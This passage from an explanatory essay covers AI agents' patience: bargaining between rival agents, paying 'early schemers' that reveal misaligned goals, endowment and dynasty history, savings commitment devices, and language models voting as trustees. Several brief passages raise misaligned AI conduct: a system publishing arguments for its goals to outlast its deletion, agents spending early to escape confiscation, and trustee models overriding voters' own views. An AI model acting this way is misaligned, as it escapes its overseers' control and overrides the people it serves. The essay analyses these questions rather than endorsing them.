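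Even without a shift in power, keeping the peace may use up more resources than war. Suppose two very patient sides have to spend a combined 30% of their resources every year to deter each other, while a war would destroy 20% of those resources. In Powell's model, at least one side would rather fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

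### How credible promises lengthen horizons

Both agents in the data centre would do better under a permanent split, with 65 units a year for the older agent and 35 for the newer one, than by fighting. The newer agent can expect only 24 units a year from a fight now (0.3 × 80), but it could demand 56 next year. If it could bind itself to accept 35, the older agent would no longer have a reason to strike now.

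The newer agent could also give up some of its future power, which Fearon notes can help a rising state avoid an attack. Suppose it accepted a smaller upgrade that gave each side an even chance of winning. It could then expect 40 units a year from fighting, so a peaceful deal could give the older agent up to 60. That is more than the 56 the older agent could expect from attacking now.

AI agents may be able to make promises credible in ways that people can't. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* mentions that commitments could be verified with interpretability tools, which examine the inside of a model. It also suggests that agents could bargain over the instructions for a successor they train together. Salib cites results in game theory to argue that AI systems could cooperate more easily than people. But an agent would still need to know that the program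 it had inspected was the one making the decisions, and that nobody would change it later.

Promises between people and AI systems may be especially hard to trust. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (2025) argues that AI capabilities could increase suddenly, causing large shifts in power before the two sides could agree on new terms. It recommends limiting these increases. One reader objected that the argument treats humanity and AI as two united sides, which seems unlikely. With several states and many AI systems involved, a threatened side might find allies but would also have more promises to worry about.

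*Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating AI systems whose goals conflict with their developers' goals if they reveal the conflict and cooperate. A system too weak to take over might have no better option. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of getting everything it wants by acting now, and its developer offers it something 40% as valuable. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, it should accept only if it thinks the developer is more than 75% likely to keep its word.

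*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests starting with deals that an AI system and its developer can complete and verify soon. Such deals require less trust, because a system that is paid on Friday does not have to rely on its developer keeping a promise next year. But they also give the system little reason to plan further ahead. To lengthen that horizon, the developer would have to make credible longer-term promises, such as not to change the system's goal for five years.

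### Why competition may favour long views

Competition can also reward patience. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will look much further ahead than we do and pay more attention to competition. Someone who cares only about the next 24 hours doesn't need to work or even eat, while someone planning for the next decade has to earn a living and maintain relationships. Similarly, a company with slightly higher costs than its rivals will probably survive this year but may not last for decades.

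These examples show why an agent with a long horizon should care about competition, but they don't by themselves show that competition will produce such agents. It might, because small differences in saving compound. If two agents start with equal wealth, and one spends all its income while the other reinvests enough to grow by 3% a year, the second will have about 19 times as much after a century.

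This advantage may not drive out short-sighted agents if something protects them from their rivals. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the great powers have largely prevented wars of conquest since 1945, which has allowed badly run states to survive. A law against seizing assets could similarly protect AI agents from stronger rivals even if they had saved little, but it would also make saving safer for other agents.

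### How often rivals can take what an agent has saved

Whether competition favours patience depends partly on how secure savings are. Suppose 1,000 agents each save one unit, their savings grow by 5% a year, and each agent has a constant risk of losing everything to a rival. The table shows their expected savings after 50 years, with continuous compounding.

| Average time before an agent loses its savings | Agents that still have their savings | Their total savings |
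|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 905 | 11,000 |
| 50 years | 368 | 4,500 |
| 20 years | 82 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 7 | 82 |

If patient agents can expect to keep their savings for 50 years, as a group they end up with about 4.5 times what they started with, even though most of them have lost everything. If they can expect to keep their savings for only ten years, the group loses more than 90% of what it started with. Competition therefore favours saving when rivals compete mainly by offering better products or lower prices, but it favours spending early when rivals can often take or destroy what others have saved. The history of endowments, some of which rulers seized, provides evidence about how often institutions lose their savings this way.

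A patient agent can also save things that are harder to take away. Knowledge that many people share is harder to seize than money in one account. One reader of *Can the AI afford to wait?* suggested that an AI could publish arguments for its goals, which might continue to influence people after the AI's developer had deleted it. The nature-reserve agent could publish its evidence as it went along, so someone else could make the proposal if the agent did not last two years.

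When an agent manages money for a principal, the principal keeps the money if the agent is replaced. A company could use a new agent every year and still keep the same investments for decades, as long as each agent followed the same plan. Frequent replacement would make the company less patient only if agents were rewarded for quick results or kept abandoning their predecessors' projects.

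## Whether long-lived institutions and dynasties out-accumulated mortal people

An owner that never dies and reinvests most of its income should hold a growing share of a country's wealth if its savings grow faster than the economy. No AI agent has existed long enough to test this, but for centuries people have created owners that don't die, including monasteries, universities, charitable trusts and companies. A family can behave like one if each generation passes on what it inherited.

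Arithmetic shows that nobody has compounded wealth at 5% a year after inflation for very long. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) considers an investor who put one dollar's worth of gold to work at that rate at the birth of Christ. By 1997 the investor would have owned a ball of gold wider than the Earth's orbit. To judge whether AI agents would do better than real owners, we need to know why those owners fell so far short and whether the same causes would hold an agent back.

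### Two bequests for two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin came close to testing this. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be lent to young tradesmen at 5%. According to *What "Miracle of Compound Interest"?*, he expected each fund to reach £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and reinvest the rest, which would grow to £4,061,000 by the end of the second century. He got the idea from a French mathematician who had mocked American optimism with a story about a man who leaves a small sum to collect interest for 500 years. According to DeLeon (1993), Franklin wrote back to thank him.

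At the time, £1,000 was worth $4,444. The table gives the growth rates that the reported sums imply.

| Fund and period | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, first 100 years | $4,444 | $391,000 | 4.6% |
| Boston, second 100 years | $92,500 | almost $5 million | 4.1% |
| Philadelphia, 1790 to 1907 | $4,444 | $172,350 | 3.2% |
| Philadelphia, 1907 to 1990 | $39,274 | $2 million | 4.8% |

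The starting sum in the second row assumes Boston reinvested the share Franklin specified. In the last row, the starting sum is what remained after Philadelphia gave $133,076 to a science museum.

Boston's fund grew less than half a percentage point a year slower than the 5% Franklin had assumed, and this alone left it a third short of the sum he expected after the first century. *The Tale of Two Trusts* (Carosa, 2017) puts the final shortfall at nearly 33% for Boston and almost 70% for Philadelphia. Those figures seem to be based on Franklin's target converted into dollars at the exchange rate of about 1990, when a pound bought far fewer dollars than in 1790. At the 1790 rate, the target was $18 million, and Boston reached a little over a quarter of it and Philadelphia about an eighth.

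Even if the funds had fully succeeded, they would not have become a growing share of American wealth. By rough historical estimates, national income in current dollars grew by slightly more than 5% a year between 1790 and 1990, so a fund that earned 5% and paid out nothing would only have kept pace. American shares returned roughly 8% a year with dividends reinvested, enough to turn $4,444 into more than $20 billion. But no trustee in 1790 could have bought a broad selection of shares, or known that the United States would be one of the best places to own them.

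The two cities also used the money differently. Boston gave up on the loans and put most of its fund into what the historian Bruce Yenawine calls "a savings company for the rich", as DeLeon reports. Philadelphia kept lending to individuals, in later years mostly for mortgages. Yenawine thinks this was closer to what Franklin wanted, so Philadelphia's fund grew more slowly partly because the city followed his instructions.

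Carosa also blames politicians, who interfered in Philadelphia in the late nineteenth century and in Boston after the Second World War. Boston's fund was five times as large as Philadelphia's in the early 1950s but only twice as large by the end.

When the two hundred years ended, many people proposed uses for the money. Philadelphia's mayor suggested a party with the entertainers Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. A judge finally put most of the city's money into a new fund for school leavers who wanted to learn a trade, and hoped that it would last beyond Franklin's two centuries. In Massachusetts, the highest court divided Boston's fund between the city and the state, and the legislature then passed a law giving all of it to a technical college.

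### Endowments that spend what they earn

University endowments are probably the modern institutions that most resemble patient agents. The economist James Tobin argued in 1974 that trustees who regard their university as immortal should have no pure time preference. He concluded that they should work out how much the university can spend every year forever, rather than how large the fund can become. Trustees who want to treat every generation of students equally have no reason to spend less on this one so that the next can have more. An agent that also had no pure time preference, but wanted the largest total benefit over all time, would save much more.

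Many American universities spend 4% to 5% of their endowments each year. If the investments return 8% and prices rise by 3%, spending 5% leaves the fund's purchasing power unchanged while the economy grows.

Yale has long used a rule that also smooths its spending. Each year it spends 80% of last year's amount, adjusted for inflation, plus 20% of what a target rate of 5.25% would allow. Suppose the endowment is $100 million and spending is $5.25 million. If the endowment then falls to $80 million and prices are stable, next year's spending is

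0.8 × 5.25 + 0.2 × 0.0525 × 80 = 5.04

or $5.04 million. A 20% loss has reduced spending by only 4%. The same rule delays spending after a good year, but it doesn't let the fund run away from the university's needs.

Harvard, founded in 1636, has the largest university endowment in the world, at more than $50 billion. That is only about 0.03% of American household wealth, and much of the endowment came from donors. Universities may also last more because of their reputations, which change slowly, than because of their savings.

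By the 1530s, England's medieval monasteries held something like a quarter of the country's land, on rough estimates. Their holdings had grown because landowners kept giving them estates in return for prayers, and because they seldom gave up land. A monastery had no heirs, and Church law restricted sales. Compound interest contributed little, since the monks spent most of the rent on food, buildings and alms.

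The founder of an Islamic waqf similarly dedicates property forever to a purpose, such as running a school or supporting his descendants, and after that nobody may sell or inherit it. Estimates collected by the economic historian Timur Kuran suggest that waqfs held about a third of Tunisia's farmland in 1883 and an eighth of Egypt's in the 1920s. Waqfs generally paid out their income, so these shares also reflect many separate gifts over centuries.

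An owner can therefore gain a large share of a country's wealth without reinvesting anything. AI agents could too, if people kept entrusting them with property and rarely took it back.

### How rulers and lawmakers responded

English lords had a financial reason to dislike owners that never died. A lord could collect a payment when a tenant died, and he controlled the land if the heir was a child, but a monastery never died or left an heir. Edward I's statutes of mortmain (French for "dead hand") of 1279 and 1290 therefore prohibited landowners from giving land to the Church without permission. The Crown often sold that permission, so the statutes slowed the transfers but did not end them. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed the monasteries and took their land, much of which the Crown soon sold. The French revolutionaries did the same to Church land in 1789, and Muhammad Ali, the ruler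 of Egypt, took over much waqf land in the early nineteenth century.

Judges limited private fortunes differently, through the rule against perpetuities. According to Topham's *The Rule Against Accumulation*, this rule limits how long an owner can tie up land so that nobody can freely sell it. In its classic form, any future claim to the property must take effect no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the owner made the arrangement. At first, no separate rule stopped income from accumulating at compound interest during that time.

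Peter Thellusson, a merchant who died in 1797, left more than £600,000 and instructed his trustees to let it accumulate until every descendant alive at his death had died. The courts upheld the will. Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, which in most cases allowed income to accumulate for no more than 21 years after the owner's death. At 5% a year, money grows to 2.8 times its original value in 21 years, and to nearly 18 times in the 59 years between Thellusson's death and his descendants' court case over the inheritance.

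Managers ran Thellusson's property, which English Heritage notes included land in Grenada, for 62 years. By the time the House of Lords decided who the heirs were in 1859, expenses had been so heavy that the heirs received not much more than Thellusson had originally left, according to *Thellusson v Woodford*. His was the most famous case of a method of getting rich that Parliament had outlawed.

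Lawmakers have since relaxed these limits. In 2009 Parliament removed the restriction on accumulation for most new private trusts in England and Wales but kept a 21-year limit for charities. South Dakota abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983. Many other American states have followed or now allow trusts to last for centuries, partly to attract business from families who want to avoid inheritance taxes. The legal scholars Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated that by 2003 about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to states that had abolished the rule. These trusts could be the best test yet of the prediction, but the oldest are only a few decades old.

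### Families over six centuries

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, compared a 1427 tax survey of Florence with the city's 2011 tax records. They had no family trees, so they used surnames. They estimated how much people with each surname earned in 1427, then checked whether people with the higher-earning surnames still earned more in 2011.

The estimated elasticity was about 0.04, which means that 10% higher earnings among ancestors in 1427 went with about 0.4% higher earnings among their descendants in 2011. Someone whose ancestors were at the 90th percentile of the distribution in 1427 would now earn about 5% more than someone whose ancestors were at the 10th, and would own about 12% more property.

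These gaps are tiny compared with those of 1427, but it is remarkable that any remain after about twenty generations. If each generation had kept half of its parents' advantage, only about a millionth would be left. For 4% to survive, each generation must have kept about 85% on average. The rate probably varied, because Barone and Mocetti also found that families changed places much less in the fifteenth century than now.

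People who share a surname may not share an ancestor. When the researchers gave more weight to rare surnames, which are better evidence of a family link, the elasticity stayed the same or rose slightly. They could match only surnames that still existed in Florence, so families that died out or moved away are missing. The matched surnames had roughly the same earnings and wealth as the unmatched ones.

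The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued, also from surnames, that families in many societies keep about 75% of their status advantage from one generation to the next. His estimates go back to 1300 in England and 1700 in Sweden. Critics reply that rare surnames often belong to particular ethnic or social groups, so his method may measure how slowly groups converge rather than how slowly families do. Even if Clark is right, a family loses half of its advantage in two or three generations. The most persistent families in these studies still drift towards the average, whereas a successful accumulator would move further away from it.

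### How long great fortunes last

The economist Thomas Piketty argues that rich families will pull ahead of everyone else if the return on capital exceeds economic growth. Arnott and colleagues object that the return should be counted only after taxes, spending and division among heirs, and that rich families keep very little of it. Of the 297 families on the first *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans, in 1982, 69 were still on the list in 2014.

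They also found that the ten richest families of 1918 lost half of their wealth, relative to national income per person, every 13 years. For the ten richest of 1930, 1957 and 1968, wealth halved every 10, 13 and 8 years respectively. The Rockefellers' listed wealth fell from almost two million times income per person in 1918 to 51,000 times in 2014.

These figures overstate how quickly money disappears. The wealth a family needed to make the *Forbes* list rose from $75 million to about $1.5 billion, so a family that had become ten times richer could still have dropped off. The ten richest families in a given year will include many that are at their peak. Tracing heirs mainly by surname misses some who inherited through a daughter. Gifts to charity count as losses, even though a foundation may keep the money invested for another century.

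The results also depend on the period. Atkeson and Irie note that American top wealth shares were high in the 1920s, fell to a low around 1980 and have risen since. The fortunes of 1918 and 1930 therefore shrank at a time when the rich in general held a falling share of wealth. Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, found that the richest families have recently become harder to displace. The correlation between a family's rank in one year and its rank five years later rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to over 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. They warn that *Forbes* may just have become better at tracking the same people.

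The most useful comparison for AI agents is with an untouched portfolio. By the central estimate of Arnott and colleagues, the wealth of the 1982 families grew sixfold by 2014, while a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds would have grown 28-fold without taxes or spending. Even the wealth of families that stayed on the list grew only 13-fold. An unusually good market raised all of these figures, but the gap between them shows how much a family could have gained by leaving its money alone.

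### Companies that could live forever

A company can legally exist forever, but in a study of more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009, about half of any group disappeared within ten years (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015, *The mortality of companies*). A company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on its age. That half-life is still nearly seven times as long as the median service life of a commercial AI model.

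A company can disappear without its shareholders losing everything. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the disappearances, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. When one company buys another, the acquired company's shareholders receive money or shares they can reinvest, much as a principal keeps the savings when a new agent replaces the old one.

Companies don't usually accumulate wealth for their own sake either. They pay dividends to shareholders, who grow old and want to spend them. Companies can last indefinitely, but this has not left people with a shrinking share of the world's wealth, perhaps because people own the companies. An AI agent that works for a person is in much the same position.

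### The cases that nobody remembers

The institutions that come to mind are the ones that lasted. A study of endowments that looked only at today's rich universities would leave out every college that ran out of money, and would probably make endowments look like a very safe way to save. Luck can also look like foresight in hindsight. Trustees of the merchant Stephen Girard's bequest to Philadelphia complained about paying taxes on some of his land until a rich seam of coal was found there in 1850.

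The same problem affects the company data. Almost no companies disappear from the database before 1975, most likely because its compilers left out those that had already failed. Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis without the early years and got similar results.

Very old companies are hard to interpret for a related reason. Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a hazard rate of 10% a year, 4,500 out of 100 million companies would survive for a century and none for two. Some companies have lasted far longer, such as Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm that was in business from 578 until 2006. But the calculation is very sensitive to the hazard rate. With a half-life of exactly ten years, which implies a rate of about 7%, nearly 100,000 of the companies would survive for a century. A few very old firms may have been unusually careful, or they may just have been lucky, given how many firms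 there were.

### Whether AI agents would lose their savings in the same ways

Spending probably did the most damage. Arnott and colleagues list ten drains on a family fortune, including fees, taxes, lawsuits and the wish to live at least as well as everyone else. If each takes 1% a year and the investments return 5%, the fortune shrinks by 5% a year and halves in about 14 years. An AI agent doesn't need luxuries, but it does need computing power. A bill of $2,000 a year would take 2% of a $100,000 fund but only 0.02% of a $10 million fund, so large funds would have an advantage. Most of the other drains depend on the principal, who still pays taxes and can spend the money at any time. If the principal is impatient, a patient agent would preserve the fortune no better than a careful human trustee would.

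Division among heirs would affect only some agents. If a fortune is halved once per generation of 29 years, each share falls behind an undivided fortune by 2.4% a year, the same as the discount rate Rogers derived from a mother and child being related by one half. Ten copies of an agent can leave their money in one fund if they all want the same forest to grow. If each copy wants to own the largest forest itself, they will have to divide the fund, and they could divide it much more often than once every 29 years.

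Agents might well avoid some of the bad investments people make. Studies that Arnott and colleagues cite found that investors in American funds earned 2.8 percentage points a year less than the funds themselves, mainly because they bought after prices had risen and sold after prices had fallen. Over thirty years, that gap would cost an investor more than half of the final sum. An agent that kept to its plan would avoid this loss. But while Boston and Philadelphia made different mistakes, thousands of funds using copies of the same model would all make the same mistake at once.

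Changes of purpose are harder to judge, because keeping rigidly to a purpose can be as harmful as abandoning it. Franklin's plan depended on apprentices, and the apprenticeship system he knew died out. In Philadelphia, a court eventually had to appoint a lawyer, Gerard St. John, to work out from a two-hundred-year-old will what Franklin would have wanted. A preserved AI agent that understood its founder's aims could have answered such questions all along, unless retraining had changed its own aims.

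Seizure was rarer than the other causes, but it usually took everything. Some English monasteries had held their land for nearly five centuries when Henry VIII took it, and several Oxford and Cambridge colleges have kept their endowments for more than seven centuries. A reasonable guess is therefore that a well-established English institution faced a seizure risk of a few tenths of a percent a year. Savings can compound for a very long time when the risk is that low, which suggests that endowments would have grown much larger if they had spent less.

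AI agents may face a higher risk of confiscation, because a court or government would probably find it easier to take money from a program than from a church with millions of believers. The risk would probably also rise as an agent grew richer. Henry VIII's officials surveyed the Church's income in 1535, and he began closing monasteries the following year. An agent that expected the same treatment would have good reason to start spending before its wealth attracted attention.

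## AI agents that help people keep to long-term plans

A person with present bias can ruin her own savings plan by deciding every month to start saving next month. An AI agent without this bias could carry out the plan for her. She would then act more patiently without caring any more about the future than before.

### Why a saver might give up control

Suppose a woman can put aside $100 every payday for a year. Each transfer lowers her satisfaction by 10 units that month and raises it by 12 units after the year ends. In the β-δ model, anything that isn't immediate is worth only β times its full value to her. Suppose her β is 0.75 and her δ is 1, so the length of the delay doesn't matter.

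On payday, saving costs her 10 and the later benefit is worth only 9 to her (0.75 × 12), so she spends the money. When she thinks about the next payday, the cost is also in the future and counts for only 7.5, which is less than 9, so she plans to start saving then. She makes the same plan every month and has saved nothing by the end of the year.

Now suppose that before the first payday she can tell an agent to make all 12 transfers, and that nobody can overrule it for a year. Each transfer is worth 1.5 units to her then (9 − 7.5), so she does. On every payday she wants to cancel the transfer but can't, and she ends the year with $1,200. If we count satisfaction equally whenever it comes, she gains 24 units (12 × 2).

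In general, if a transfer costs c and brings a later benefit b, such an agent helps when

c < b < c/β

With these numbers, b must lie between 10 and about 13.3. Below 10 she wouldn't want to save even when planning ahead, and above 13.3 she would save without help. She also has to know about her bias, or she won't see any need for an agent.

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) analyses several commitment devices for people who know they have a present bias. Such a person can set up rewards for herself along the way and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what she could have. Removing later options, as a deadline does, is more effective.

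There is some evidence that handing a decision to software works like a commitment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, reports that people act more fairly in bargaining games when a programmed agent plays for them, apparently because they can't change course on impulse. But it also cites studies in which delegation made people more selfish or led them to cheat. These games involve conflict with other people, so they are weak evidence of whether an agent would help someone stick to a diet.

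### What older commitment devices achieved

Save More Tomorrow, a plan for workplace pensions, asks employees to commit part of their future pay rises to savings. They give up nothing when they agree, and their pay never falls. They stay in the plan until they reach a set limit or opt out. At the first company to try it, 78% of the employees who received the offer joined, according to *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* (Benartzi and Thaler, 2013). *Save more tomorrow* (2004) reports that those who joined raised their saving rate from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months.

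Many employers now enrol staff in a pension automatically, and some also raise contributions every year unless the employee objects. Early studies suggested that these policies had large effects on saving, but *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) found much smaller effects over a longer period. It compared about 62,000 people hired by nine American firms in the year after the policies began with about 56,000 hired in the year before. The early studies' method gave an average effect of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6%.

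The difference arose partly because employees without automatic enrolment soon raised their own contributions, and partly because many people refused the yearly increases. In a larger sample of 21 pension plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase. People also withdrew 42% of their pension balances when they left an employer. Present bias could explain both the initial success and the later withdrawals, since someone who puts off opting out of a pension may also be quick to spend it once she can.

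Choi and colleagues suggest making old pensions harder to cash in and carrying a worker's contribution rate over to the next job. An AI agent could carry the rate over without any change in the law, by enrolling the worker at her old rate whenever she changed employers.

Locked savings accounts are a stricter device. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 clients an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or sum they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 202 clients opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to sign up. After a year, savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group. After two and a half years, the increase had shrunk to 33% and was no longer statistically significant.

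The average also doesn't show how few people used the account. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) reports that half of the 202 made no deposit after opening it, and that only six of the 62 who had chosen a target sum reached it within a year.

John ran an experiment in the Philippines with an account that required regular deposits. Savers chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they stopped. Offering this account raised savings about four times as much as offering a locked account, but 55% of those who opened it broke their contract and paid the penalty. Nearly everyone either stopped right after the first deposit or completed the plan. If bad luck had caused the failures, more people would have stopped partway through, so John thinks many had chosen the wrong contract.

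Four in five had picked the smallest penalty available. The saver in the example could also choose too small a penalty. On payday, saving looks 1 unit worse to her than spending, so only a penalty above 1 would make her save. If she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects saving to look only 0.4 units worse and may choose a penalty of 0.5. She will then pay it every month and save nothing. An agent that had watched her spending for a year might estimate her β better than she could.

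### Savings apps and AI advisers

Robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, have improved people's financial decisions in several studies, but relatively few people have adopted them. Simpler automation also helps. In *Set it and Forget it*, Gargano and Rossi (2025) studied an Italian app that lets users set rules such as investing €50 every month. Notifications to randomly chosen new users roughly doubled the share who set a rule, from about 15%, and the researchers estimate that the rules substantially increased users' saving.

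Users who deposited by hand earned 1.5% a year less than the funds they invested in, because they bought after prices had risen. Those who automated all their deposits had no such gap. But the typical user dropped a daily deposit rule after five months and a monthly one after nine, and people often suspended their rules when markets fell.

An app can also change behaviour without making decisions for its users. In *Personal Financial Information Presentation and Consumer Spending*, Levi (2025) tested an app that converted users' net worth into a monthly income for life. Users cut their discretionary spending when the app presented this figure as the amount they could afford to consume and displayed it prominently beside their past spending. The effect lasted for the eight months of the experiment and faded over the next eight.

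Language models could both give financial advice and act on it. About half of American and British adults say in surveys that they already use them for financial guidance. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year of their lives. Virtually all of the simulated people had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas over a fifth of the real respondents in every age group had less than that.

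The advice may have been too patient. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that a rational saver would need a yearly discount factor of 1.034 to accumulate as much as someone following the advice. At that rate, satisfaction in 30 years counts 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today. Gemini 3 Flash's figure was higher, at 1.054. When the researchers replaced people's own requests with a detailed one that mentioned lifetime planning, GPT-5.2's figure fell to 0.990, which would give satisfaction in 30 years 74% of today's weight.

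The model may recommend more saving than people need to allow for them falling short. This could make sense for advice, but an agent that moved the money itself would hit the target every time and leave the person it works for with too little to spend. GPT-5.2 also recommended that retired people withdraw no more than 4% of their savings a year in over 98% of cases. It advised people who had lost a job to cut their spending roughly in half, even when they had plenty saved.

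These results differ from those of Fish and colleagues, who found that models discounted a user's money at roughly 4% to 11% a year. The studies don't strictly conflict, because they tested different models, and one measured choices between payments while the other measured lifetime saving. But a principal can't assume that an agent that seems sensible in one kind of decision will be about as patient in another.

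The simulation also shows only what would happen if people followed the advice. *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education*, a randomised trial with college students that runs until May 2027, should provide some evidence on whether AI tools change what people do.

### Voting as a person would, or for her long-term good

An agent can serve a person's present wishes or its own estimate of her long-term interests. Political theorists draw the same distinction between a delegate, who votes as constituents would, and a trustee, who uses his own judgment about what is good for them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested language models in each role.

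In one study, GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. Four models then voted on behalf of each person on policies where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, and on contested ones, such as immigration. As delegates, the models predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how good each outcome would be for the person at different times, and a formula turned the scores into a vote.

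In one version, the models scored six five-year periods and the researchers applied an exponential discount factor. In another, they gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied the weight w on the long term. For example, Claude predicted that Maria, a Republican who looks after her elderly parents, would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it gave a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. The totals are

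Yes: 55(1 − w) + 70w = 55 + 15w

No: 75(1 − w) + 50w = 75 − 25w

so the trustee votes yes if w is above one half. The discounting alone decides whether it agrees with her.

When trustees gave heavy weight to the long term, they moved towards expert opinion. Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% of voters to nearly 100%. On contested policies, however, they moved towards the opinions the models gave when not representing anyone. For GPT-4o, agreement with its own view rose from 63% to 83%. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% on average across the models.

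The change was greatest for Republicans. On contested policies, delegates for Republican voters agreed with the model's own view 19% of the time, compared with 62% for long-term trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. The models' own views tended to be liberal, so the long-term trustees mostly changed conservative votes.

The improvement on expert issues is hard to interpret because the models already agreed with the experts there. A trustee that voted according to its own opinions would have produced much the same results on both kinds of policy. A better test would use policies on which the model's own view is wrong, since a trustee that foresaw the consequences should vote against that view. The voters were also fictional, so nobody could say whether the trustees had served them well. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking real people whether they would accept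 a trustee once they understood the trade-off.

### When the principal changes her mind

An AI agent meant to hold a user to a long-term plan has to decide what to do when she tells it to stop. If it always obeys her latest instruction, it can't hold her to the plan. It may even make quitting easier. Pension defaults work partly because opting out takes effort, while telling an agent to cancel takes one sentence. The agent also can't hold her to a savings plan if she can log in to her bank and move the money herself.

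An agent that refuses has the opposite problem, because it overrides what she wants now in favour of what she wanted before. It isn't obvious that her earlier wishes should take priority, since she may have learned that she is seriously ill or that the plan was a mistake. If Gabaix and Laibson are right that impatience is often just poor foresight, a lock would also stop her from using her later, better judgment. She would instead need a clearer picture of the consequences when she decides, which is closer to what Levi's app provided.

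Delays and limited overrides avoid the worst results of both approaches. Suppose making a $100 transfer usually reduces the saver's satisfaction by 10 units, but in an emergency reduces it by 30, leaving her 18 units worse off overall. The table shows her total gain over the year under four rules, counting present and future satisfaction equally.

| What the agent does when she asks to stop | Ordinary year | One month's emergency | Out of work for the last six months |
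|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never stops | 24 | 4 | −96 |
| Stops after one more transfer | 24 | 4 | −6 |
| Stops at once, but only for a proven emergency | 24 | 22 | 12 |

The delay works because it takes away the immediate reward for quitting. Cancelling would affect only later transfers, and she wants those to go ahead unless her circumstances have really changed. The delay doesn't help in a sudden emergency. The locked accounts in the Philippines allowed for emergencies by releasing money to clients who brought a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or proof that they were moving away. After six months nobody had used these exceptions, so they don't seem to have tempted people to cheat.

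A bank has to list its exceptions in advance, whereas an AI agent could recognise an emergency that nobody had thought of. But if the agent listens to reasons, its principal can argue with it every payday. A simpler compromise is to protect only part of the plan. John cites theoretical work by Manuel Amador and colleagues which finds that people who value both commitment and flexibility do best when they have to save a minimum amount in each period. The agent could insist on saving $50 a month and leave the rest to its principal.

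### Agents that work for the seller

A company could use an agent to exploit present bias. Suppose a shop offers our saver something worth 100 units today in exchange for payments that will cost her 125 units later. Today she values those payments at about 94, so she accepts. The day before, she would have valued the purchase at only 75 and refused. A seller's agent that could tell when she was most tempted would make its offer then.

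A shopper's AI agent could hold sellers' offers for a day, if that is long enough for the purchase to stop feeling immediate. Sellers could respond with offers that expire within the hour. The shopper could tell her agent to reject those automatically, but she would then miss some real bargains.

Companies can already profit when people misjudge their future behaviour. John mentions American gym members who chose contracts that were too expensive for how rarely they went, and Philippine banks that charge fees on accounts their owners have abandoned. Companies may also have little reason to sell products that help people keep to their plans. Ashraf and colleagues note that a bank may not find such a product profitable if most customers either have no self-control problem or don't realise they have one.

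It therefore matters who pays for the agent. GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard's investment products in 7% of its answers, although fewer than 3% of people had named any specific fund or share. This doesn't show that anyone influenced the advice, but a paid recommendation would be hard to spot among unpaid ones.

### Plans that outlast the principal

A person might also want an agent to continue a plan after her death. In English and American law, an agent's authority normally ends when its principal dies, so the software would have to work for an executor or a trustee. The model would also be replaced several times over the course of the plan, so the plan would be safer in a legal document than in one agent's memory.

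Suppose a woman leaves $20,000 for her six-year-old granddaughter and asks an agent to advise the trustee on paying it out after the girl turns 25. At 19, the granddaughter wants all of it to start a business. The grandmother has died, so the agent can only predict what she would have said, and nobody can correct it if it is wrong.

The agent also has less reason to refuse the granddaughter than it had to refuse the saver. The saver had agreed to the lock and stood to gain from it, but the granddaughter never agreed to anything. A delay could still protect her from an impulsive decision. The grandmother could also have given a living relative the power to release the money early. That relative would judge the business, treating the agent's prediction of what the grandmother would have said as one piece of advice.

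## Whether patient AI agents would grow richer and more influential than their principals

The agent that helps manage the granddaughter's $20,000 may be far more patient than she is, but patience can't make it richer than her, because it owns none of the money. To overtake people, AI agents would need their own savings or unchecked control over other people's. They would also need a lot of time, because a difference in patience affects wealth and influence slowly.

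### How fast a patient saver pulls ahead

Suppose a saver lives entirely off her investments, which return r a year, and has a discount rate of ρ. If she puts off spending some money for a year, she will have r more of it, but she gives next year's satisfaction ρ less weight. If her spending grows at a rate g, she will also be richer next year, so an extra dollar will mean less to her. Economists use θ for how fast extra consumption loses value. When her consumption rises by 1%, the value of one more dollar falls by about θ%. She has no reason to change her plan when the return exactly makes up for both losses:

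r = ρ + θg, so that g = (r − ρ)/θ

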